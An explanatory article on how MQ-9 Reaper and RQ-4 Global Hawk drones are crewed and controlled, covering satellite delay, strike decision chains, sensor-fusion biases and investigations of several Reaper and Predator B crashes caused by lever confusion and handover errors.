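# Military drones and the pilot's changing role: remote piloting, sensor fusion and oversight of lethal decisions

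## How a military drone is flown, and who does the work

A military drone is an aircraft that a crew flies or directs from the ground, with no one on board. Armed forces use drones mostly to watch. One aircraft can circle above a road or a village for most of a day and send live video to people thousands of miles away. Some drones also carry weapons. The best-known armed type is the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller aircraft built by the American company General Atomics. It entered US Air Force service in October 2007. It has a wingspan of 66 feet and can carry up to eight Hellfire missiles as well as guided bombs. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper*, a fact sheet from January 2025, it is used mainly to collect intelligence and secondarily to strike targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* lists its endurance as 27 hours, or 34 for an extended-range version.

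Moving the crew to the ground did not reduce the number of people needed. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists 14 pilots, 14 sensor operators, 10 mission coordinators, a video crew of 30 and 55 maintainers among the staff for one 24-hour patrol.

People disagree about what to call these aircraft. "Drone" is the everyday word, but many in the trade dislike it because it suggests a machine that acts on its own. "Unmanned" is true of the aircraft but leaves out the crew. The US Air Force prefers "remotely piloted aircraft". *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says this term suits the Reaper, whose pilot flies with stick and rudder. It says the term suits the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft, less well because a person directs it with a keyboard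 and mouse.

### One flight, from take-off to landing

A Reaper flight usually needs two crews in two places. A launch and recovery crew works near the airfield, often in or close to the country where the aircraft will operate, and starts the engine, taxis and takes off. It uses a ground radio antenna that needs a clear line of sight to the aircraft. The radio reaches about 170 miles, according to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*. The crew need not be military. The contractor Amentum supplies pilots and sensor operators for launch and recovery, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Reaper lost on 31 August 2025.

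Once the aircraft has climbed high enough, the launch crew switches on its satellite terminal and hands it to a mission crew, usually in the United States. The Air Force calls this arrangement remote split operations, and Clausen describes it step by step in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*. It keeps most of the people at home and can spread a single flight across three regions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), a crew in Africa launched a Reaper in September 2023, and a crew in Ohio then flew it on a mission in the area of US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East.

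The handover requires care because each crew has its own ground control station, the room or shelter with the screens and controls, and the switches in the two stations may not match. In *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a set of interviews for NASA by Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, one pilot described such a mismatch during preflight checks. The first station had the engine at idle and the parking brake on, while the second had the power at 80 per cent and the brake off. When control passed to the second station, the engine revved and the aircraft jumped its wheel chocks.

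The mission crew then flies to the assigned area and watches it. An air operations centre, the headquarters that plans flights for a whole region, decides where the aircraft goes and what it does there, and can change the task during the flight. A second centre at the crew's own wing handles weather and makes sure rested crews are available. The crew watches for so long that others relieve its members during the flight. A crew at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota flew the August 2025 flight for 19 hours. The sensor operator had been on shift for eight hours when a supervisor took the pilot's seat so that the pilot could go to the toilet. Task & Purpose's *Details in an Air Force crash report open window on drone flights* (2025) reports that on a flight from Missouri in December 2024, a second pilot took over after about two hours and a second sensor operator an hour after that.

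Most flights end without a shot. If troops on the ground need a strike, a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who directs aircraft against ground targets, calls the crew by radio. The controller describes the target, and the crew finds it on camera and confirms with the controller that it is the right one. Once cleared, the pilot fires a missile, which steers towards a laser spot that the sensor operator keeps on the target. If someone calls a halt in time, the sensor operator can move the spot to open ground while the missile is in the air.

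Afterwards the mission crew flies the aircraft back towards its base and returns it to the launch and recovery crew, who land it.

### The satellite delay

The second crew exists because of a delay in the satellite link. A communications satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stays above one point on the equator, is about 36,000 kilometres up. A command must travel up and back down, some 72,000 kilometres, which takes radio waves 0.24 seconds. The picture showing the result takes as long to come back, and processing at each step adds more. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* puts the one-way delay at between 0.25 and 1.0 seconds. Hobbs's chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* gives a round trip of a second or more by satellite, compared with about 0.1 seconds each way through a nearby antenna.

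The Reaper cruises at 230 miles an hour, or about 100 metres a second. It lands more slowly, but even at half that speed it travels 25 metres or more before its view of the runway reaches the pilot, and about as far again before a correction takes effect. If a gust drops the left wing, the pilot sees the drop half a second late and moves the stick. Nothing seems to happen, so the pilot moves it further. By the time the first correction shows on the screen, the second is already on its way and rolls the aircraft too far to the right. Correcting that roll causes another error in the same way. McCarley and Wickens note in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace* that operators facing long delays tend to make one input and wait to see its effect. That works for pointing a camera, but there is no time to wait when the aircraft is close to the ground.

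Thirtyacre measured the effect of delay in a simulated dogfight. Twenty-nine fighter pilots flew 348 engagements with different delays, and Thirtyacre scored their final position from −1 (directly in front of the enemy) to 1 (directly behind). A delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by 0.406 in the high-speed fights. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more they also lost control of their speed. A dogfight is a harsher test than a landing, and these pilots had a more agile aircraft than their opponent, but the same overshooting could make a Reaper hit the runway. In *MQ-9 Reaper keeps eyes on targets*, an airman in a launch and recovery crew in Afghanistan told Dubois that "you do not want any delay" between take-off and landing.

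Software on the aircraft can also do the landing, so that the quick corrections never cross the satellite link. In July 2023, Air Force student crews from New Mexico landed two Reapers in North Dakota entirely by satellite, using an automatic take-off and landing function. A human crew still watches for trouble. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that ten maintainers went, where older deployments took about 55 and a control station. *MQ-9 Satellite Launch & Recover* (Garden, 2023) shows that a crew in the United States launched and recovered a Reaper in Kuwait the same way that month. By 2024 the Air Force was describing such landings as "becoming standard practice" in *MQ-9 Reaper lands at Shaw in historic first*. The classic two-crew flight is therefore becoming less common. Satellites in low orbit may also shorten the delay itself.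 The manufacturer, GA-ASI, reports in *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* that they did so in early tests.

### Who does what

The pilot flies the aircraft, commands the mission and fires the weapons. The sensor operator, at the next workstation, points the cameras and radar and guides laser-guided weapons to the target. The pilot can fly the aircraft from either workstation, so the two can change seats if the pilot's equipment fails. During launch and recovery there is nothing to observe, and the sensor operator works more like a co-pilot, checking temperatures and fluid levels.

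The third crew member, the mission intelligence coordinator, talks to the unit on the ground, command centres, airspace controllers and other intelligence agencies, but does not operate the flight controls or the camera. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MICs provide vital support to Predator, Reaper mission*, the coordinator also collects information on targets and makes sure the other two crew members understand what comes next in the mission.

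The screeners, who sit further away, are intelligence analysts, often in another state or country. They watch the same live video and report what it shows, usually by typing into a chat room. Clausen says they can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun. That is the Air Force's account of its own people at their best, and the 2010 strike in Uruzgan depended on this kind of judgement. Forces News describes a similar role in Britain, where an image analyst at the Royal Air Force base at Waddington works out what the target is and passes that on to the people who decide.

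A two-seat combat jet such as the F-15E Strike Eagle splits the work in much the same way. The pilot sits in front of a weapon systems officer, who runs the radar and the targeting camera and guides the bombs. The Reaper's sensor operator does roughly the same job but is usually an enlisted airman rather than an officer. The two crews' working conditions differ more. The jet's crew can look out of the canopy, stays together for the whole flight and makes many of its judgements unobserved. A Reaper crew has only its screens, may change several times before the aircraft lands, and shares its main view with dozens of people, who may have their own opinions about what it shows.

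### What the pilot loses and gains

A pilot in a cockpit can hear the engine note change, feel the seat drop in turbulence, see ice build up on the windscreen and smell burning, all without trying. A remote pilot gets this information only if a designer has provided a sensor and a display for it. Williams (2008), in *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, adds that the senses reinforce one another. People notice a faint flickering light more easily when a sound comes with it. Similarly, a pilot who hears the engine fade while a gauge falls will probably recognize the fault sooner than one who has only the gauge.

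One remote pilot told Hobbs about an aircraft that had a stuck throttle and climbed past the height at which it should have levelled off. A pilot in the cockpit would have felt that it was still climbing, but the remote pilot found out from the digital read-out, when the aircraft was already 300 feet too high.

Pilots also lose peripheral vision, because the camera gives a narrow view that crews compare to looking through a soda straw. Another pilot told Hobbs and colleagues that when the sensor operator swings the camera during a landing, the aircraft appears to be turning, and the pilot has to concentrate on not reacting.

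However, the remote pilot is safe, can hand over when tired, and, unlike a fighter pilot, can call spare colleagues in to help. When the engine failed on the August 2025 flight, the pilot who had left for a break came back and stood by as a safety observer, and another colleague arrived to help with communications and checklists. The remote pilot also knows far more about the place below than a jet crew passing over it for a few minutes. A pilot quoted by DVIDS, a US military media service, says that ten hours above one target teaches a crew where the school and the mosque are, and "which people are the bad guys with utmost certainty". It is easy to believe that crews learn the buildings, but long watching can make them feel certain about the people whether or not they are right.

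### Three ways to control an aircraft

A pilot can fly a drone by hand, moving the stick, rudder and throttle and correcting all the time. McCarley and Wickens expect this method to be the most tiring, and delay harms it most. In a second method, the pilot gives an autopilot commands such as a heading, a height, a speed or a circle to hold, and software moves the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft steady between commands. In a third, the aircraft follows a stored plan of points on a map while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Delay matters least here, but the person may notice trouble late and be slow to intervene. McCarley and Wickens also found that preparing a plan for a fully automated aircraft could take many weeks.

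One aircraft may use all of them in a day. Even a hand-flown drone needs a stored plan for lost link, when the radio or satellite connection fails. According to Hobbs, the aircraft usually carries on with its last command while a timer runs, since many breaks last only a moment. If the link is still down when the time is up, the aircraft switches to the plan, which may be a climb to regain the signal or a route to a safe place. The pilot has to keep that plan up to date, as often as every ten minutes. In one case a crew did not update it, and the route to the next point ran through high ground. The next crew caught the mistake at the handover, before the link failed.

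In the third way of working, which psychologists call supervisory control, a person sets goals and watches software carry them out. Olson and Wuennenberg's *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's division of the job into planning, teaching (entering the instructions), monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring is the weak part, because operators of automated aircraft tend to look at the displays where they expect a change, just after they have typed something in. If they miss an error in that first look, they may not find it for a long time.

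The same two officers, Olson and Wuennenberg, set out a scale of automation that helps explain two phrases common in arguments about weapons. With a person *in the loop*, which they call management by consent, the system proposes an action and waits until the person agrees. With a person *on the loop*, or management by exception, the system acts unless the person stops it. In a strike, the first means that a person must approve the release of a weapon, while the second lets the system release it unless a person intervenes. Neither guarantees much thought. Consent means little if the person has a few seconds and no way to check the proposal, and a veto depends on someone noticing in time what the system is doing and why. Confusingly, engineers also say "in the loop" of a pilot who flies by hand, so a Reaper crew is in the loop in both senses when it flies manually and fires a missile.

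### Joining the data, and two ways to misread it

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors or sources into one picture of what is where. The simplest kind blends infrared and daylight video from the Reaper's camera turret into a single image, though the crew can also watch each stream separately. A harder kind combines different types of evidence. For example, a radar might show something moving north along a road at 50 kilometres an hour, while a receiver picks up a mobile phone somewhere within 300 metres of it and video of the same stretch shows a white pickup. If the three keep matching as the pickup turns off at a junction and stops at a house, software or an analyst can treat them as one object, a white pickup with that phone inside.

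This is still an inference. If the phone was in the car behind, and that car took the same turning, the fused picture now shows the wrong person in the pickup and looks as tidy on the screen as a correct one would.

Two kinds of error can follow, and people often confuse them. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst shows it by accepting the label on the pickup without looking at the phone data, or by missing a child by the house because the software did not flag one. Confirmation bias is reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, and it can occur without a machine. A crew convinced that the driver is a fighter may interpret a stop at a shop as a meeting and a quick departure as an attempt to flee. A machine's label can also create the belief that the crew then confirms, so one strike can involve both errors. Knowing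 how often the software is wrong and being able to see the raw data help reduce automation bias. For confirmation bias, it helps more to ask someone who has not heard the crew's theory to describe the video.

### Who decides on a strike

The crew does not normally choose its own targets. A commander with what the US military calls target engagement authority approves them. When troops are in contact with an enemy, this is usually the ground force commander. Otherwise it may be an officer in an operations centre or a strike cell, a small team that runs strikes from a distance. The exact rules vary by theatre and mission, but American operations usually divide the work as follows.

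| Person | What that person decides or does |
|---|---|
| Commander with engagement authority | Decides whether the target is lawful and whether the expected gain justifies the expected harm to civilians; approves or refuses the strike |
| Military lawyer | Advises the commander on the law; does not approve the strike |
| Joint terminal attack controller | Checks that the crew has the right target; clears the aircraft to fire; can call an abort |
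| Pilot | Decides whether to fire once cleared; can refuse or break off |
| Sensor operator | Keeps the camera and laser on the target; can speak up, and can steer a laser-guided missile away |
| Mission intelligence coordinator and screeners | Report what they see and know; can object, but cannot approve or forbid |

Before anyone fires, the people in this chain need positive identification, the required certainty that the person or object is a lawful military target. In principle, several people can stop a doubtful strike, but how well each can check it depends on what they can see independently. A commander on the ground may have no video and know the scene only from what the crew says over the radio. The crew may in turn be relying on a line of text from a screener. If the first description is wrong and nobody checks it against the video, each later approval is based on the same mistake.

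## The MQ-9 Reaper: hand flying from the ground, and the crashes it produced

A Reaper pilot has much the same controls as a pilot in a cockpit: a stick, rudder pedals, and a row of levers for the engine, propeller and flaps. In a simple aeroplane, a cable or rod joins each lever to the part it moves, which makes a mismatch between them unlikely. In a ground control station, the lever only produces a number, which software turns into a command and a radio sends to the aircraft. A lever can therefore do different jobs on different consoles, and its position can fail to match what the aircraft is doing. Crews have lost aircraft because of both problems, and also by reaching for the wrong lever.

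The condition lever, which controls the fuel supply, comes up repeatedly in these accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how the lever worked in a station that the border service used in 2006.

| Lever position | Pilot's console | Camera operator's console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine runs | Opens the camera's iris |
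| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Aft | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the air ("feathering") to cut drag | Narrows the iris |

In normal flight the pilot's lever stood forward and the camera operator's stood in the middle.

### Syracuse, 2020: two levers an inch apart

On 25 June 2020 a Reaper from a New York Air National Guard training squadron took off from Syracuse airport. The pilot was an instructor with 705 hours on the Reaper and almost 2,000 on its smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator. *USAF MQ-9A Reaper Lever Confusion*, a commentary by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, reproduces the main findings of the Air Force's investigators, who timed the flight to the second.

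The aircraft left the runway at 13:24:14. About seven seconds later, at 150 feet, the crew was running the after-take-off checklist, which includes raising the flaps, the hinged surfaces on the wing that add lift at low speed. Raising them requires pushing the flap lever forward to its middle position. The condition lever was about an inch away and the same colour, and neither lever had a label. The pilot, who was concentrating on the head-up display and the climb, pulled the condition lever back to the middle instead. This closed the fuel valve, and the engine lost power.

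The display showed "Check Condition Lever". The crew started the emergency steps for an engine failure, but the pilot mixed up the levers again and pulled the flap lever all the way back. This lowered the flaps to 45 degrees and increased drag, whereas the same movement of the condition lever would have feathered the propeller and reduced drag. The Reaper hit the ground 21 seconds after the engine lost power, struck some runway lights, spun round and stopped about 600 feet past the end of the runway.

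The investigating officer named the pilot's mistake as the cause and the console's design as a substantial contributing factor. The levers were close together, unmarked and the same colour, and had no guard. The investigators wrote that "an inexperienced, fatigued, or confused crewmember" could easily mistake one lever for the other. Aerossurance points out that this pilot was neither inexperienced nor tired, which leaves confusion, and that the investigators did not explain it. They also did not discuss the levers' shapes, which differ so that a pilot can tell them apart by touch, though this evidently did not prevent the mistake when the pilot was looking elsewhere.

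The display showed the name of the right lever, but a pilot who believed the flaps had just gone up had no particular reason to connect a dead engine with that movement, and had only 21 seconds to work it out. At 150 feet, even a correct diagnosis might have come too late.

### November 2015: a station with the wrong settings

On 24 November 2015, another New York Air National Guard crew was flying a Reaper in the Middle East when its generator failed, leaving the aircraft on battery power. According to the U.S. Air Force accident report, the launch and recovery crew at its home airfield was 80 minutes' flight away, and another was 20 minutes away. After such a failure, the rules required a mission crew more than 45 minutes from home to use the nearer launch and recovery crew. The mission crew switched off equipment to save power, tried several times to reset the generator, and calculated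 that the batteries would last through a handover and a landing.

Arranging the handover took far longer than the flight to the other airfield. The mission crew's coordinator had to go through the director of the wing's operations centre, who was unavailable at first. The coordinator left a message, called again ten minutes later, and got the radio frequencies at about 14:05 Greenwich time, about 50 minutes after the first warning. The second crew took control at about 14:32. By then the aircraft had been in the air almost as long as it would have taken to fly home.

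The second crew typed "ours" in the chat room. The word "beta" immediately lit up on the mission crew's display. In beta mode, which pilots normally use to slow down on the ground, the propeller blades reverse their pitch and push backwards. The Reaper, at 14,000 feet, slowed to about 75 knots and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. The second crew typed "take it back", but the aircraft had already lost its link. It fell 8,000 feet in under a minute with nobody in control.

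The mission crew reconnected to the aircraft by satellite just above 6,000 feet. All three of its flight control assemblies, which make controlled flight possible, had failed during the fall. The instructor on the crew swapped seats with the trainee pilot and steered the aircraft into unpopulated ground, destroying $9.9 million of equipment. The second crew explained in the chat room that "all of our detent calibrations were set wrong".

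A detent is a notch that holds a lever at a setting. The calibration determines which lever positions mean forward thrust, idle and reverse. The same type of station could fly either a Predator or a Reaper, but someone had to move a pin on the throttle and change settings in the computer racks to switch between them. The investigators thought the pin or the rack settings could have been wrong. The report establishes fairly well what happened, but because the investigators could not interview the second crew, it does not establish whether the crew skipped the check, misread it or had last used the station for a Predator.

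The mission crew could hardly have prevented this. It passed on the aircraft's details and ran its own checklist, and the procedure left the receiving crew to check its own station. No one tested whether the receiving station's levers worked correctly until they were already controlling the aircraft.

### Nogales, 2006: the camera lever that stopped the engine

US Customs and Border Protection flew the same type of aircraft, which the manufacturer called the Predator B, along the Mexican border. A pilot employed by General Atomics sat at one console, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from a nearly identical one. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could switch control to the agent's. The checklist required the pilot to match the lever positions on the two consoles first, because the agent's condition lever was normally in the middle position to lock the camera's iris. In that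 position, it would stop the engine as soon as the agent's console took control of the aircraft.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reports that the pilot began a second turn at the controls at 3 a.m. on 25 April 2006, and that soon afterwards a screen went blank, came back and froze. A log in the station listed 16 such lockups since the previous December. Similar trouble had delayed the flight's take-off until a technician swapped circuit cards between the two consoles.

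The technician told the pilot to change consoles. The agent got up and left the station. The pilot, who later admitted being in a hurry, switched without using the checklist. Control passed at 03:32:57. A second later the recorder showed the lever in the stop position, and at 03:33:01 an engine warning appeared on the lower display.

The fault was easy to miss. The second console's head-up display was not showing engine data, because a camera operator does not need them, and the lower display listed several warnings without ranking them by urgency. Every fault set off the same tone, and the technician thought it meant that a satellite link had dropped. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height and concluded that the second console had frozen as well.

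The crew then cut power to the ground antenna so that the aircraft would start its lost-link plan and climb to 15,000 feet. This would have been a reasonable response to a different problem, but without fuel the aircraft could not climb. The engine could restart automatically only while a backup satellite link was running, and the aircraft had shut that link down to save its battery. It had also shut down its transponder, which reports its identity and height to air traffic control, so controllers lost track of it as it sank out of its reserved airspace. An instructor whom the pilot had phoned for help came in and saw that the levers on the console were in the wrong places, but by then the aircraft was too low for the antenna to reach. It hit a hillside at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

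The second console had in fact been working. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the pilot should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and restart the engine. It named the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the instructor, who had to be in the station for this pilot to be allowed to fly. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator, whose console has no condition lever to match, and 27 on the Predator B. According to the training record, the pilot had not completed the modules on handovers on the ground and in the air.

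A crew flying for the US Coast Guard had already stopped the engine of a very similar aircraft in much the same way in July 2004, but restarted it. In its report on a 2012 Reaper crash in the Seychelles, the U.S. Air Force found that a contractor's operator had shut off the engine by moving the condition lever. The Syracuse shutdown came eight years later. Four shutdowns in 16 years, by people from different organisations, are hard to explain by pilot error alone, and the lever probably contributed.

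One proposal after the Nogales crash was to block a change of consoles while the levers were in different positions. The National Transportation Safety Board could not evaluate the proposal in its October 2007 letter because the border agency and General Atomics had not yet released the design details. Such a block would probably have saved the aircraft at Nogales, but it would not have helped at Syracuse, where there was no change of consoles and the remedy was a guard over the lever or more space.

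### How often drones crashed, and why

*Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) covers all 30 of the Air Force's Class A Predator mishaps from fiscal years 1997 to 2006, meaning those that caused more than $1 million in damage or killed someone. The rate was 23 per 100,000 flight hours up to 2003 and under 11 from 2004 to 2006, while the Air Force's overall rate was slightly below two. But the Predator's record was close to that of the F-16 in its own early years, so some of the gap came from the aircraft being new.

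The same study produced the often-repeated figure that human error caused 80% of Predator crashes. That figure comes from a small sample, 12 of the 15 accidents from 2004 to 2006. Investigators had attributed only six of the previous 15 to operators. The rate of operator-error crashes, however, stayed at about nine per 100,000 hours (six-fifteenths of the earlier overall rate of 23, and twelve-fifteenths of the later rate of 11). Crashes from other causes fell from about 14 to about two per 100,000 hours. The operators' share rose because the aircraft broke down less often.

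These numbers are rough, and the crews also changed in those years. Nullmeyer and colleagues report that pilots were less experienced and that at least half of new sensor operators came straight from basic training. They also found that equipment design problems were still a cause or major factor in almost half of the later accidents, so a crash attributed to human error often involved a badly designed console too.

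By 2013 the lifetime rate was 7.58 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours for the MQ-1 and 4.58 for the MQ-9, according to Taranto's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (2013). For the Reaper, that is one mishap in about 22,000 hours, or roughly one in every thousand 20-hour flights. Lifetime rates include the early years, when mishaps were more frequent, so they overstate the current rate for a maturing aircraft. These figures also predate the satellite landings of 2023.

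Taranto also studied a set of 88 mishaps from fiscal years 2006 to 2011 in which human error played a part. *Impact of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Type on Operations* (Tvaryanas and Maupin, 2013) covers the same set. The threshold for inclusion was $20,000 of damage, much lower than for Class A. Predators accounted for 69 of the mishaps and Reapers for 19. The Air Force flew both aircraft from the same kind of ground station with the same pool of pilots, which allowed a natural experiment. The Reaper is far heavier and cruises nearly three times as fast, so if the aircraft itself shaped the mistakes, the two should have had different patterns of error.

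Tvaryanas and Maupin built a statistical model for each type of error, estimating the odds that it appeared in a mishap from 16 background factors, the type of aircraft, and combinations of the two. None of the final models included the type of aircraft. Taranto instead tried to predict the type of aircraft from the errors, and found that only one category, organisational climate, helped. All three researchers concluded that standards for pilots should depend more on the ground station than on the aircraft.

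This conclusion goes further than the test supports. Every crew used the same type of station, so the data cannot show what would have happened with a different one. The lack of a difference between the two aircraft is also weak evidence, because one of them supplied only 19 cases. Tvaryanas and Maupin warn that a real difference may have been too small to detect. For example, investigators cited cognitive factors such as inattention in 63% of the Reaper mishaps and 39% of the Predator ones, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance.

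The same paper has better evidence that the control station contributed to crew errors. When investigators cited the technological environment, which includes the design of the console, the odds of a misperception error were 7.7 times as high as in other mishaps, and the odds of a judgement error were 3.1 times as high. The misperception estimate is very uncertain because only 17 of the mishaps involved that error, but even the low end of its plausible range, 2 to 31, is a doubling of the odds.

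### What investigators choose to record

All of those numbers depend on a coding scheme called the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. It builds on the psychologist James Reason's model of an organisation as slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens when the holes line up. The first of its four levels covers what the operator did, such as pulling the wrong lever. The second covers the conditions at the time, including fatigue, distraction and the layout of the controls. The third covers supervision, and the fourth covers the organisation, including its budgets, training and purchasing. Investigators mark which detailed codes they think played a part, and a researcher can then record each accident as a row of ones and zeros.

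A zero may mean that a factor was absent, that nobody looked for it, or that the investigators looked and preferred another explanation. The Syracuse investigators marked unintended operation of a control, fixation, and inadequate controls and switches, but nothing under supervision or organisation, as Aerossurance notes. Syracuse therefore appears in a spreadsheet as an accident without an organisational cause, although the condition lever had been stopping engines since 2004 and somebody had decided to keep using it without a guard.

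The causes found for the Nogales crash depended heavily on who did the coding. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues applied the scheme to the facts the National Transportation Safety Board had collected. They listed causes at all four levels, including the lack of a simulator, confusion over who could approve a pilot, and too little analysis of the system's reliability. They thought the designers could have foreseen the fault in the automatic restart, which needed a satellite link that itself needed engine power. The Board had recorded some of this as background and criticised the operator's oversight, but its statement of probable cause began with the pilot.

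Taranto tested the codes by having an aerospace medicine specialist and an aerospace physiologist recode a sample of the 88 mishaps. Their agreement with the original investigators was moderate to good, which suggests the coding was consistent, but recoding cannot supply information that the original investigators never sought. Nullmeyer and colleagues list reviews that put the share of military drone accidents due to human error at 16%, 17%, 67% and 68%. The reviews covered different aircraft and different sizes of accident, and they also disagreed about what to count as human error. If a pilot stops an engine with a badly placed lever, one analyst could reasonably attribute the crash to human error and another to equipment.

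### Automatic landing and the crash at Kanoya

Landing was an obvious task to automate. Nullmeyer and colleagues found that the Predator's serious landing accidents generally began with a bounce that damaged the landing gear and the camera ball. Delay in the controls, the narrow camera view and the pilot's overcorrection contributed, and some pilots continued a poor approach when they should have aborted it and tried again.

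The satellite landings of 2023 cut the number of people needed near the airfield. If one station can control the aircraft from takeoff to landing, crews also avoid the risk of handing it to a second station whose levers have the wrong settings, as happened in November 2015.

Automatic landing probably has a more modest effect on accidents. In the 2007 study, more than two-thirds of the serious accidents began between take-off and landing, when a Predator spent nearly all its time. Even perfect automatic landings would not have prevented most of the serious accidents, nor would they have saved the Reapers shot down by enemy fire.

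An accident at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023 shows what can go wrong when a pilot and software share control of a landing. According to the U.S. Air Force report, the pilot was a qualified instructor with more than 1,500 hours on the Reaper. The aircraft was meant to land automatically, but it was too high on its approach, so the pilot took over and landed it by hand. The aircraft touched down normally at 02:02:11, and the pilot pulled the throttle back to idle, as the procedure requires.

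Three seconds later the radio link to the aircraft failed. As designed, the onboard software set the engine to full power to take the aircraft back into the air, away from people and buildings, until the link returned. At 02:02:23 the Reaper lifted off again. At 02:02:29 the link came back and control returned automatically to the pilot's console. The throttle there was still at idle, so the engine went to idle just above the runway and the aircraft stalled. Eleven seconds after the link returned, the pilot pushed the throttle fully forward and pulled the nose up steeply, which deepened the stall. The Reaper hit the runway at 02:02:44 and was a total loss, at $21.5 million.

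The crew had a loud beep, a red warning and an automatic camera switch from daylight to infrared to alert them. They saw that the aircraft was going round but did not realise that the lost-link software was flying it. The standard drill was to push the throttle forward to match the software's setting, or to switch off the ground antenna so that the link could not return at a bad moment. The sensor operator should also have checked the throttle. The investigators blamed the crew for missing these steps. They also blamed the loss of the link, which a damaged antenna cable and a degraded fibre-optic connection had helped cause. The crew had experienced link problems every day of the deployment, which should have prepared them, as the investigators say, although a warning that goes off every day also becomes easier to ignore.

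The Kanoya crash resembles the Nogales crash more than a bad landing, because in both cases control moved to a console with a lever in the wrong position, and the aircraft responded to the lever's position. A person made the switch at Nogales, with a checklist available, whereas the switch at Kanoya happened automatically six seconds after lift-off, so the crew had to have prepared for it.

### Does automation remove error or move it?

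Supporters of automation can point out that the software at Kanoya detected the lost link and got a heavy aircraft off the ground without help. The danger came from returning control to a manual setting. If the aircraft had been landing automatically when the link failed, restoring the link would not have returned control of the engine to the pilot's throttle. On this view, more automation would prevent accidents like the one at Kanoya. It might also have prevented the one at Syracuse, where the pilot would have had no reason to touch either lever if software had raised the flaps.

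The opposing view is that the errors move to setup and monitoring, where they are harder to see. The Nogales crash offers some support. The pilot who prepared that flight had programmed an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, although the aircraft was operating at about 15,000. Another contractor had picked the points on the stored route from a satellite-image website, where some pictures were up to three years old, and neither it nor the border agency checked by any other method that the route avoided populated areas. Such a mistake has no effect until the link fails, perhaps hours later with a different crew on duty. Nullmeyer and colleagues had already found that autopilot modes and changes to programmed waypoints came up often in the Predator's en-route accidents.

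Setup errors were there all along, so "move" is slightly misleading. A wrong calibration destroyed the Reaper that crashed in November 2015, and no automatic landing was involved. When software takes over the hand flying, hand-flying errors become rarer, so setup and monitoring errors make up a larger share of the errors that remain, just as operators' share of the blame rose when engines became more reliable. A larger share does not by itself mean more crashes. Automation creates a new error only where it adds a new opportunity for one, such as the automatic return of control at Kanoya.

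Checklists are the usual defence at these moments, but they can distract pilots from flying the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force found that the pilot in a 2016 crash on a Nevada test range had prioritised finishing the handover checklist and missed warnings that the aircraft was slow and about to stall. The pilot then added power instead of following the stall drill, and the Reaper spiralled into the ground.

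Carrigan and colleagues preferred a system that warns the crew and refuses to transfer control while the controls do not match, reasoning that designers should expect operators to make mistakes. This suits a change of consoles better than a link that returns in mid-air, when refusing the pilot control could also be dangerous. But the aircraft at Kanoya could have kept its own power setting until the pilot's throttle matched it. That would not have required a fully automatic landing or relied on the crew to remember the drill in the fifteen seconds before the link returned.

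## The RQ-4 Global Hawk: directing an aircraft with a mouse

The control station of an RQ-4 Global Hawk has no stick or throttle lever, so its pilots cannot pull the wrong lever or take over a station with the throttle in the wrong place, as Reaper crews did. The unarmed aircraft, built by Northrop Grumman, carries cameras, radar and radio receivers above 50,000 feet and stays up for many hours. Software taxis the aircraft, takes off, flies the route and lands. The pilot follows the flight on a screen and uses a mouse and keyboard to change what the aircraft does next. Most of what can still go wrong involves errors in the stored flight plan or a pilot who misunderstands what the plan will make the aircraft do.

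### Commands and the stored plan

Planners start work weeks before a flight. They lay out the route as a chain of waypoints, map points that each have a set height and speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Oil Leak, Improper Mission Planning Caused 2018 RQ-4 Crash* explains that the software follows "stitched" waypoints automatically. "Unstitched" waypoints are spares, such as an emergency airfield, and the aircraft goes to one only if the pilot selects it.

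The pilot can depart from the route only in certain ways. *Global Hawk Operational Overview* lists six commands for doing so. Its author, Molinari, was a Global Hawk pilot with a test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

| Command | What the aircraft does | What happens to the stored route |
|---|---|---|
| On-track control | Changes height or airspeed | It keeps following the route over the ground |
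| Override | Flies the heading, height, climb rate or airspeed that the pilot enters | It leaves the route until the pilot sends it back |
| Suspend | Flies an oval holding pattern | It pauses the route |
| Go to | Flies straight to a chosen waypoint | It picks up the route again from there |
| Return to base | Flies a stored route home | It switches to that route |
| Land | Flies to the start of the approach, then lands | It skips the rest of the mission |

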